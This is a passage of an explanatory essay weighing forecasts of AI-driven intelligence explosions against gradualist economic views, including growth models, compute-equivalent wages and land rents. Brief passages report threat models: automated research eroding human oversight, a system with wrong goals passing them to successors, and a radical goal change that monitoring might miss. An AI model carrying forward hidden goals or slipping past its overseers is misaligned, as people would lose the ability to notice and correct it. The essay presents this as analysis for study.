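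One objection is that the inputs are guesses. The median r of 1.2 began as a measurement of 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden raised it to about 4 to account for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2 because compute would be fixed and software closer to its limits. Each adjustment has a reason, but slightly different judgements could have put the result well above or below the threshold of 1.

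Guesses like these also determine the probabilities. If the pace stays constant after the jump, a sixfold jump is enough to fit three years of overall progress into one. On the logarithmic scale that Davidson and Houlden use, about 60% of their assumed range for the jump lies above six, and their headline probability is also about 60%. Their 60% chance that progress accelerates after the jump is the share of their assumed range for r that lies above 1.

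Davidson and Houlden accept most of this. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations, call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and offer an online version where readers can enter their own numbers. They still conclude that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. The threefold figure is defensible because many combinations of inputs produce it, but the tenfold figure depends on the distance to the limits, which they consider their most uncertain estimate. The GPT-2 record is a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. The largest gain in training efficiency they found in historical data was a hundredfold over three years, while their median case needs room for a hundred-billion-fold gain.

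### AI 2027 and its milestones

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, reaches a more dramatic result. It relies less on r and more on estimates of how long each step would take people without AI. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The next step is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the work of the best human researcher, including choosing what to try.

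The forecast gives a 15% chance that the superhuman coder already has the skills of a superhuman researcher. If it doesn't, people working without AI would need about four years to develop the superhuman researcher from the superhuman coder, with an 80% range of one and a half to ten years. The superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress five times as fast. If that pace stayed constant, the four years would shrink to a little under ten months and the range to between four months and two years. Further improvements along the way would shorten these times more. Like Davidson and Houlden, the forecasters assume no growth in training compute.

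This method shows how much the forecast depends on each judgement. Someone who thinks people would need fifteen years for that step gets three years instead of ten months from the same multiplier. The multiplier is just as uncertain as that estimate. Davidson and Houlden report that AI 2027's analysis of specific gains, such as smaller experiments and less wasted compute, implies a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder and a 417-fold one from a superhuman researcher. Almost all of the difference comes from the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Their own model gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

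The AI 2027 scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027. Its *Timelines Forecast* gave somewhat later dates after criticism in May 2025, and a completely new model followed that December. A later date for the coder does not by itself imply a slower takeoff, because the takeoff forecast begins whenever the coder arrives.

### Three loops, with different delays

AI can improve software fastest, but it could also improve chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop for each of the three.

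In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and data, which produce better AI. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model, although fine-tuning an existing one is quicker. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines for chip factories. Factories then need many months to adopt the better designs and produce a useful number of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, and each new factory takes years to build.

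AI will probably take over software work first, then chip engineering, then chip production. AI companies have detailed records of how their staff write and test software, and computers can check much of that work automatically. Chip engineers pass on a lot of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves less for a model to learn from, and their experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

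The loops build on one another, which gives three kinds of explosion.

| Kind of explosion | What AI has to automate | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Many months | About 75% | 10<sup>18</sup>-fold |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip design and chip production | Years | About 90% | 10<sup>23</sup>-fold |

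Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability of acceleration at 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, assuming that AI has already automated the work and that neither regulation nor war interferes. Chip production is the slowest feedback loop but also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build, which puts r at 1, the threshold for acceleration. Any improvement in their design pushes r higher, unless the growing difficulty of extracting raw materials outpaces improvements in technology.

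AI progress could still accelerate rapidly without a sustained software explosion. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and a hardware explosion starts later. In another, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate, and a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s but eventually reaches doubling times of months or less because there is so much room for growth.

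The full-stack case matters most for energy, because the 10<sup>23</sup>-fold ceiling assumes that AI and robots capture energy on a vast scale across Earth. If they captured all of the sun's output, the ceiling would be about 10<sup>32</sup>-fold. A software explosion would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, while a full-stack explosion would give more influence to countries with a large industrial base and permissive regulation. Forethought gives China and the Gulf states as examples.

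### When several weak loops combine

Forethought treated the loops informally when estimating its probabilities. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put the loops into a single growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The model is a network of research sectors in which a discovery in one can make research in the others more productive. For example, better chips help AI research, and better AI helps chip design. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

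A simplified example shows how feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can do so together. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency. This loop would fade on its own because r is well below 1. Suppose the same effort also improves chips by 0.3 doublings and earns enough revenue to increase the number of chips by 0.2 doublings. The size of the automated workforce depends on software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips multiplied together, so it grows by 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 doublings. Each doubling of effort now produces more than one further doubling, so growth accelerates.

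Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, a result called a singularity. In practice, growth would accelerate only until it met a limit that the equations leave out.

Six years is also much longer than a fast takeoff, but most growth of this kind comes near the end, so an observer might see several years of brisk progress before anything looked explosive. The strongest assumption is that software research is completely automated at the start. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks which resist automation do not change the outcome if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Estimating how quickly AI would do so in practice requires empirical evidence that a growth model cannot provide.

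Feedback can also pass between developers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as r does, but across several developers at once. If improvements spread from one developer to another, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single developer is. Such an explosion would have no obvious single source, and no developer could tell from its own results alone that it had begun.

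### The argument that Chan and colleagues make

By September 2026, the idea had supporters well beyond Forethought. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Davidson and Eth were also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their work. The paper claims that an explosion is possible and consistent with the existing evidence, and that governments should prepare for one even though it is far from certain.

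The argument starts with the size of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it leaves no capacity for customers. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

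Chan and colleagues also argue that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a great increase in their number and speed should matter too. The comparison is suggestive, but losing nine-tenths of a team can slow progress more than a tenfold expansion speeds it up, especially if the team's experiments already use every available chip.

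Chan and colleagues argue that AI is taking over a growing share of AI research, whereas people still did most of the work in chip design, where better chips run better design tools but have not led to explosive progress. After full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

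They give four reasons why this might not be enough: research gets harder, experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time. They regard the evidence on these frictions as incomplete and find no direct evidence on the last one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes from theory that the length of the development cycle limits amplification once research becomes very fast.

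Their worked example assumes that only the first friction matters. They average published estimates for three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This result depends on λ as much as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast, as if a larger team had no trouble dividing up the work. With the same r but the heavy penalty for larger teams that Davidson and Houlden use at their median, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about six years. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues leave out any initial jump when AI takes over, which accounts for most of the speed in the typical case of Davidson and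 Houlden's simulation. The two calculations show similarly rapid progress for quite different reasons, so their agreement is weaker support than it first appears.

Chan and colleagues warn more generally that economists have tested these equations on growth rates of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold for a research workforce that doubles every few months. For example, adding a million researchers does not speed up work on a problem whose steps must be solved in sequence.

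If an explosion happened, Chan and colleagues think it would leave too little time to deal with new dangers. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Automated research could also weaken human control. As people did less of the work, they would lose the expertise to notice faults, and a system with the wrong goals could pass those goals on to its successors. A state or company with exclusive access to such systems might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these dangers might not follow, because AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it did at everything else, and experiments, supply chains and regulation would still slow down new technology.

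AI companies hold much of the evidence that would narrow these estimates. Chan and colleagues say that outsiders can't estimate r properly without knowing how developers divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures, as well as the share of research that AI carries out and the pace at which algorithms improve. They also argue that governments should prepare ways to slow down automated research before an explosion begins, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking.

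## The case for a gradual takeoff spread across many firms

In the models of Davidson and of Chan and their co-authors, progress can speed up inside a single developer while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Many economists and some AI researchers expect a slower or more widely shared advance. Their reasons differ, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. Robin Hanson argues that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world. Paul Christiano accepts very fast change but thinks it will be continuous. Growth economists point to the tasks that AI cannot do, which would hold back total output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect explosive growth eventually, but mostly from AI doing ordinary work.

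### Hanson: innovations that any firm can use

Hanson objects to a "local" explosion, one that happens inside a single project. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a small team that races ahead after finding one big innovation in AI architecture. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how this could happen when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate. A project can't outgrow the rest of the world unless it innovates faster. He grants that better software makes it easier to write more software, but other firms benefit from that too.

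Trade strengthens his point. Suppose a firm produces 2% of the innovations in its AI system and gets the other 98% from published research, suppliers and new recruits. If AI makes the firm's own researchers 20 times as productive, its total supply of innovations rises by only 38%. To double the supply, its researchers would have to be 51 times as productive. Any innovations the firm sells or leaks also help its rivals.

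In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gave a probability of "much less than one percent" to a scenario in which one AI agent grows very powerful while its goals change radically. The scenario requires a single large advance that improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these features is rare, and the combination is rarer. He also thinks owners who test and monitor a profitable, powerful system would probably notice a radical change in its goals. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that insect intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments. If human intelligence is similar, no single insight will reproduce it.

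*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects Hanson's reliance on past trends, arguing that nobody would use the history of economic growth to predict what a 100-megaton bomb does to a city. The comparison shows that trends can fail, but it applies to AI only if AI is like a bomb, which Hanson disputes.

The size of an automated workforce is a more serious problem for Hanson's argument. With even a fraction of the automated researchers that Chan and his co-authors think OpenAI's chips could run, a project would no longer be small in Hanson's sense, and it might not need the other 98%.

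Hanson's argument implies that from 2026 to 2028 several developers will stay fairly close together and none will pull ahead through a secret breakthrough. The record so far mostly supports him. The leading systems have come from enormous training runs, for which compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI both report much heavier use of AI in their own research, so neither has the feedback loop to itself. The trend in secrecy is less favourable to his argument, because a developer can keep a lead for longer when less is published. Little is public about the compute behind models released since 2024, or about how the gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) grow with scale.

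### Christiano: a slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that before any AI system can speed up research enormously, another will speed it up moderately and already be worth a great deal of money. His reasoning is that a slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to build than the best one, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it first. He expects investors to then pay for the obvious improvements, which leaves fewer easy gains for a later project to pick up all at once.

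Continuous change can still be extremely fast. If AI made research 1.3 times faster in one year, then 2, 4 and 10 times faster in the years after, every system would have a recognisable predecessor.

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the best counterexample but thinks they had unusual causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. In response to Yudkowsky's comparison with apes, he argues that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees that were good at science or technology, so it could leave large gains in those abilities untouched until quite late. AI companies try to make every generation as useful as they can, so they are less likely to overlook such gains.

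He also treats AI research as one human activity among many. He expects AI to overtake people at many other activities before it overtakes them at AI research, so the economy should already look very different by the time automated research takes off.

One good reply is that usefulness can jump even when ability improves gradually. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. A customer might have no use for the first agent but replace a whole department with the second. Another good reply is that AI companies can adopt a new system much faster than anyone else, so AI could transform research before it transforms the economy, even if each system were only slightly better than the last.

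Christiano's prediction of continuous progress has held up well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude.

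His economic prediction has less support so far, and the next two years could test it severely. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To double over the four years to the end of 2028, it would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If output instead grew normally through 2028 and doubled in 2029, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. His view therefore implies either very rapid growth very soon or a later takeoff.

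### Weak links: why infinite productivity need not bring infinite output

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the economists' case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Production consists of many tasks, and most of them are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. The tasks that improve slowly are weak links that limit total output. Charles Jones gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s and can invert a matrix very quickly, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to do tasks such as deciding which matrix to invert.

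Suppose an economy needs two equally important groups of tasks, and machines can do the first group but not the second. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of each that it completes. A simple formula for total output *Y* when the two are complements is:

1/Y = ½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b

At the start, *a*, *b* and *Y* all equal 1. If machines make the first group twice as productive, *Y* rises to 1.33. If they make it a hundred times as productive, *Y* rises to 1.98. If they make it infinitely productive, the first term vanishes and *Y* is 2. Similarly, a driver who could cover the first half of a journey's distance instantly would only double their average speed, because the second half would take as long as before.

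Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general result. If the tasks that become infinitely productive initially account for a share *s* of spending, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. In the example above, *s* and σ are both 0.5. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3. They put software at about 2% of US output and cognitive work at about a third.

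| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of everything (50%) | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The gains grow very quickly from left to right, and if σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from technologies much less flexible than AI. The formula also treats everyone who did the automated tasks as idle. In the example with two groups, if those people could do the remaining tasks equally well, *b* would double and output would quadruple.

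Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Machines have improved at any given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people, so growth came mainly from handing more tasks to machines. In their model of the future, automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research makes further automation possible.

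Jones and Tonetti run this model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Their results therefore do not rule out an explosion, but it would take decades.

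The historical estimates behind both speeds are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a procedure they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that new ideas in the model improve productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate feedback loop for AI research and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.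 These objections concern how long the weak links will last, which past data can't settle for a technology that might eventually do every task.

The slow version of the model implies US growth of about 2% a year through 2028. That fits the evidence so far, since Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI's measured contribution to output remains small compared with its measured capabilities. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But ordinary growth over the next few years would be little evidence about the long run. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow version with three different long-run outcomes, one of them explosive growth, and the growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

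The risks could be high even if growth is slow. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because nearly every link must improve before the economy grows much faster, while an attacker needs to break only one. A system that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: invention is faster than adoption

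Jones's model assumes that firms use a machine as soon as it becomes the cheaper option. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Adoption is often slowest because organisations, professional rules and laws also have to change.

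Electricity shows why an AI takeoff could be gradual. Early factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the factory around many small motors, which meant new buildings and new ways of organising the work. In slides from February 2026, Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Jones also notes that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

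Recent surveys support this view. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. They may overlook their staff's informal use of AI, and their forecasts could easily be wrong. But the figures are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for 2026 to 2028, and far below what an economy-wide takeoff would produce.

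The best reply is that an AI takeoff may not depend on the wider economy adopting AI. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors before it can use a new model, but an AI company can use the model for its own research on the day training ends, and both the work and most of its results are digital. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but these changes took months rather than the decades that electrification took.

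This reply greatly weakens the normal-technology view as an argument against a software explosion, but leaves its forecast for most other industries intact. Slow adoption could still limit funding for AI research, since developers eventually need customers, though for now they rely mostly on investors who expect AI to earn money later. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that some abilities come only from experience in the world. For example, an AI system cannot learn how a particular hospital works by rewriting its own code.

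### Erdil and Barnett: broad automation or automated research

Erdil and Barnett agree with Davidson that AI could eventually make the economy grow many times faster, but they disagree with him about how. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research is a small part of the economy, and that much past growth came from accumulating capital and learning on the job. Researchers also do many different things, from planning projects to dealing with colleagues and equipment. Erdil and Barnett think an AI system that could do all of them could do most other jobs too, so by the time it could automate research, it would already have transformed the wider economy.

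Growth theory supports the first half of this argument. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if research stayed as it is, whereas automating research alone might not. Robots that build more robots can multiply without new inventions. Limited land and minerals would slow this growth but need not stop it. Trammell and Korinek assume that people and machines account for 95% of production costs and natural resources for 5%. In their model, 1% annual improvement in technology would then support economic growth of 20% a year after full automation, compared with about 1.5% now.

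The second half of the argument, that AI must be able to do most jobs before it can automate research, is less certain. A takeoff in AI research requires only a system that can do enough to keep making better AI, even if it can't do everything a scientist does. Research can also add almost nothing to one year's output but still determine how fast AI improves the next year.

Cunningham and colleagues give separate conditions for progress to accelerate in the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and in the broad ones that raise output. Progress in algorithms accelerates if a 1% rise in their efficiency increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Progress in broad capabilities accelerates only if this effect also outweighs any decline in how much they gain from better algorithms.

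Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the rate of new improvements by 1.2%, but makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further efficiency gains. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, their efficiency is growing 58% faster than at the start, while broad capabilities are growing 21% more slowly. A developer would see progress speed up on its own benchmarks, while a customer who wanted help with negotiations or nursing would see it slow down.

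Algorithms are easier to check than most other work, so Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They expect it to affect mathematics and much of programming before less tidy kinds of work.

Erdil and Barnett's view implies that most of AI's economic value from 2026 to 2028 will come from ordinary work, and that AI will not fully automate research before it can do most other jobs. Revenue at the leading developers has grown about threefold a year, so customers find AI useful, but the largest reported productivity gains have been in work close to AI research. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between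 1.4- and 2-fold. Most firms in the executives' survey reported no gain. So far, this pattern fits the narrow account better, although helping researchers is much easier than replacing them.

The gap between narrow and broad ability might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That would remove much of the data shortage that holds back broad capabilities. Other industries could then change much faster than their recent experience suggests, though they would still need time to install machines and rewrite their rules.

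## The case that competition will shift resources from people to computation

If many firms share in the advance, as Hanson and Christiano expect, perhaps no single owner could seize everyone else's resources, but people could still be outbid for them. Electricity, land and building materials usually go to whoever pays most, and the owners of computers can pay more if computers turn these resources into more valuable output than people do.

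The usual precedent is the decline of horses. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and that both were more profitable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. Food became cheaper, so a lack of it did not cause the decline. Nobody planned to get rid of horses, but the population collapsed because their owners each made a sensible decision. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, however, so anyone making this argument has to explain why something similar could happen to people.

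### Hutter's and Hanson's computational economies

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of intelligent programs and asked how its growth would affect the people outside it. He distinguished an inward explosion of computing power, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward explosion, in which ever more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. A tenfold inward expansion could run on the same power station, while a tenfold outward one would need ten times as much electricity and land.

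Hutter considered an inward explosion interesting and an outward one a threat. In an outward explosion, people would soon have to compete for resources with a more intelligent rival. He thought they could probably only flee, and only until the expansion became too fast to escape. He noted that computing was already growing both inward, through faster computers, and outward, through more of them. His outward explosion ends only when the computers have used up all the matter they can reach, so it describes what happens if nothing else stops it.

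Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) analyzes an economy whose workers are emulations, software copies of particular human brains. If an emulated lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, anyone who makes another copy gains $45 an hour. People therefore keep making copies until the extra lawyers have driven the fee down to about $5. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent cannot live on that. Hanson expected humans to live on investments and property instead of wages.

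The result does not depend on copying brains. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson argued that computers raise wages as long as they mostly make human work more productive, but that wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices once computers can do most jobs.

### The compute-equivalent wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar limit for every kind of work. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In his model, the amount of a given kind of work that gets done is:

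X = L + Q/α

Here L is the number of hours people work, Q is the compute devoted to the same work, and α is the compute needed to replace one human hour. An extra hour from a person therefore saves α units of compute. If each unit could produce output worth A elsewhere, no employer will pay more than A × α for the hour, which is called the compute-equivalent wage.

Suppose AI needs 50 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping, and each unit could earn $0.40 in another use. A bookkeeper can then charge at most $20 an hour. If a better algorithm does the work with 10 units, the limit falls to $4.

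Restrepo assumes that α eventually stops falling, so the wage settles above zero, but it also stops rising. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, doubling the compute roughly doubles output, but an hour of bookkeeping is worth no more than before. Nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of compute, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

This could happen quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, and that the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months. If that growth continued, the chips would match the computing power of 8 billion human brains after about eight years. In Restrepo's model, if replacing each person's work required as much compute as a whole brain, labour would then earn at most half of all income, falling to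 about 0.1% after another eight years.

People might still do some jobs without competition from AI. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. He suggests that live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. But employers leave these jobs to people only when wages are too low for automation to be worth the compute.

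How workers experience the change depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate the easiest tasks first, people move gradually to the remaining ones, and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are lacking, a profession can earn a large premium for the one task that AI cannot do, then lose that premium suddenly when someone automates the task. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips could start out closer to the gradual case, because there would be too few chips to use every new ability everywhere.

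Restrepo also argues, more optimistically, that workers as a group must earn at least as much with AI as they did before. He imagines some workers withdrawing to a zone without AI and producing as they do now. Suppose a thousand of them together earn $50 million a year today, and the AI economy would pay them only $40 million. Moving them to the zone would then raise total output by $10 million. But a competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so no such gain can exist.

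This argument applies only to the total, so individual workers could still lose. It also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would still need fields, buildings and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument no longer holds for wages when other inputs are scarce, although the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A farmer who owned her fields could gain, while a tenant could become unable to afford the rent.

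### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett, who with Ege Erdil expects most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, thinks land and energy may eventually decide the matter. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. AI that can do any job adds to L just as more workers would.

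If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, output grows by less than n. Wages fall by a factor of n<sup>c</sup> and rents rise by a factor of n<sup>1−c</sup>, where c is land's share. The table shows the result for two possible values of c.

| Growth in labour and capital | Change in wage if land's share is 5% | Change in wage if land's share is 10% | Land that an hour's wage can rent |
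|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | −11% | −21% | One-tenth as much |
| 1,000-fold | −29% | −50% | One-thousandth |
| 1,000,000-fold | −50% | −75% | One-millionth |

The changes in wages are surprisingly small. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and see no appreciable rise in it. At 5%, technology would have to improve by only 41% to cancel a thousandfold expansion's effect on wages. But in this equation better technology raises rents as much as wages, so it leaves the last column unchanged. A worker could afford far more software and medicine than today but still be unable to rent a field or a flat. Her ability to buy food would depend on how much land was needed to produce it, which technology can also reduce.

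The equation holds land's share of income constant, which may be too optimistic. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed a harsher case in 2019, where people and machines cannot easily make up for a shortage of the fixed resource. As Trammell and Korinek explain, that resource's share of income then rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and growth eventually stalls. Almost nothing would be left for wages or for the owners of the machines.

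Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a hard limit in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But they find that even with a constant resource share, wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people and new technology improves only the machines.

If data centres bid up the price of electricity, a worker's living costs rise, but so does the cost of the AI that competes for the worker's job. The compute-equivalent wage therefore rises too. Suppose AI uses 5 kilowatt-hours to do what a person does in a day, and the person's food, heating and housing require 50 kilowatt-hours a day.

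If AI can do a day's work with about 5 kilowatt-hours, and electricity makes up nearly the whole cost of running it, a person can earn at most the price of about 5 kilowatt-hours for the same work. This is a tenth of what the person needs, whatever the price of electricity. If AI needed 100 kilowatt-hours, the wage could cover the person's needs twice over. The wage could also cover those needs if AI used only 5 kilowatt-hours but electricity made up just a tenth of its cost, with scarce chips accounting for the rest, because the wage could then buy 50 kilowatt-hours.

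Wages could therefore fall below subsistence if AI became very energy-efficient and chips became cheap. Barnett expects AI to eventually produce more than people from the same energy, since people tire and did not evolve for office work. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the resulting labour shortage pushes pay back up. Once AI can fill every vacancy, that shortage no longer occurs, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running AI.

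Wages could also fall in the short run if AI workers multiplied faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. If labour earns 60% of income, a tenfold increase in labour with everything else fixed would cut wages by 60%. Barnett thinks faster innovation may well offset this for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

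Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125. He does not calculate these figures from the equation. His long-run argument is stronger than his estimate for 2045, because physical limits to innovation could be centuries away.

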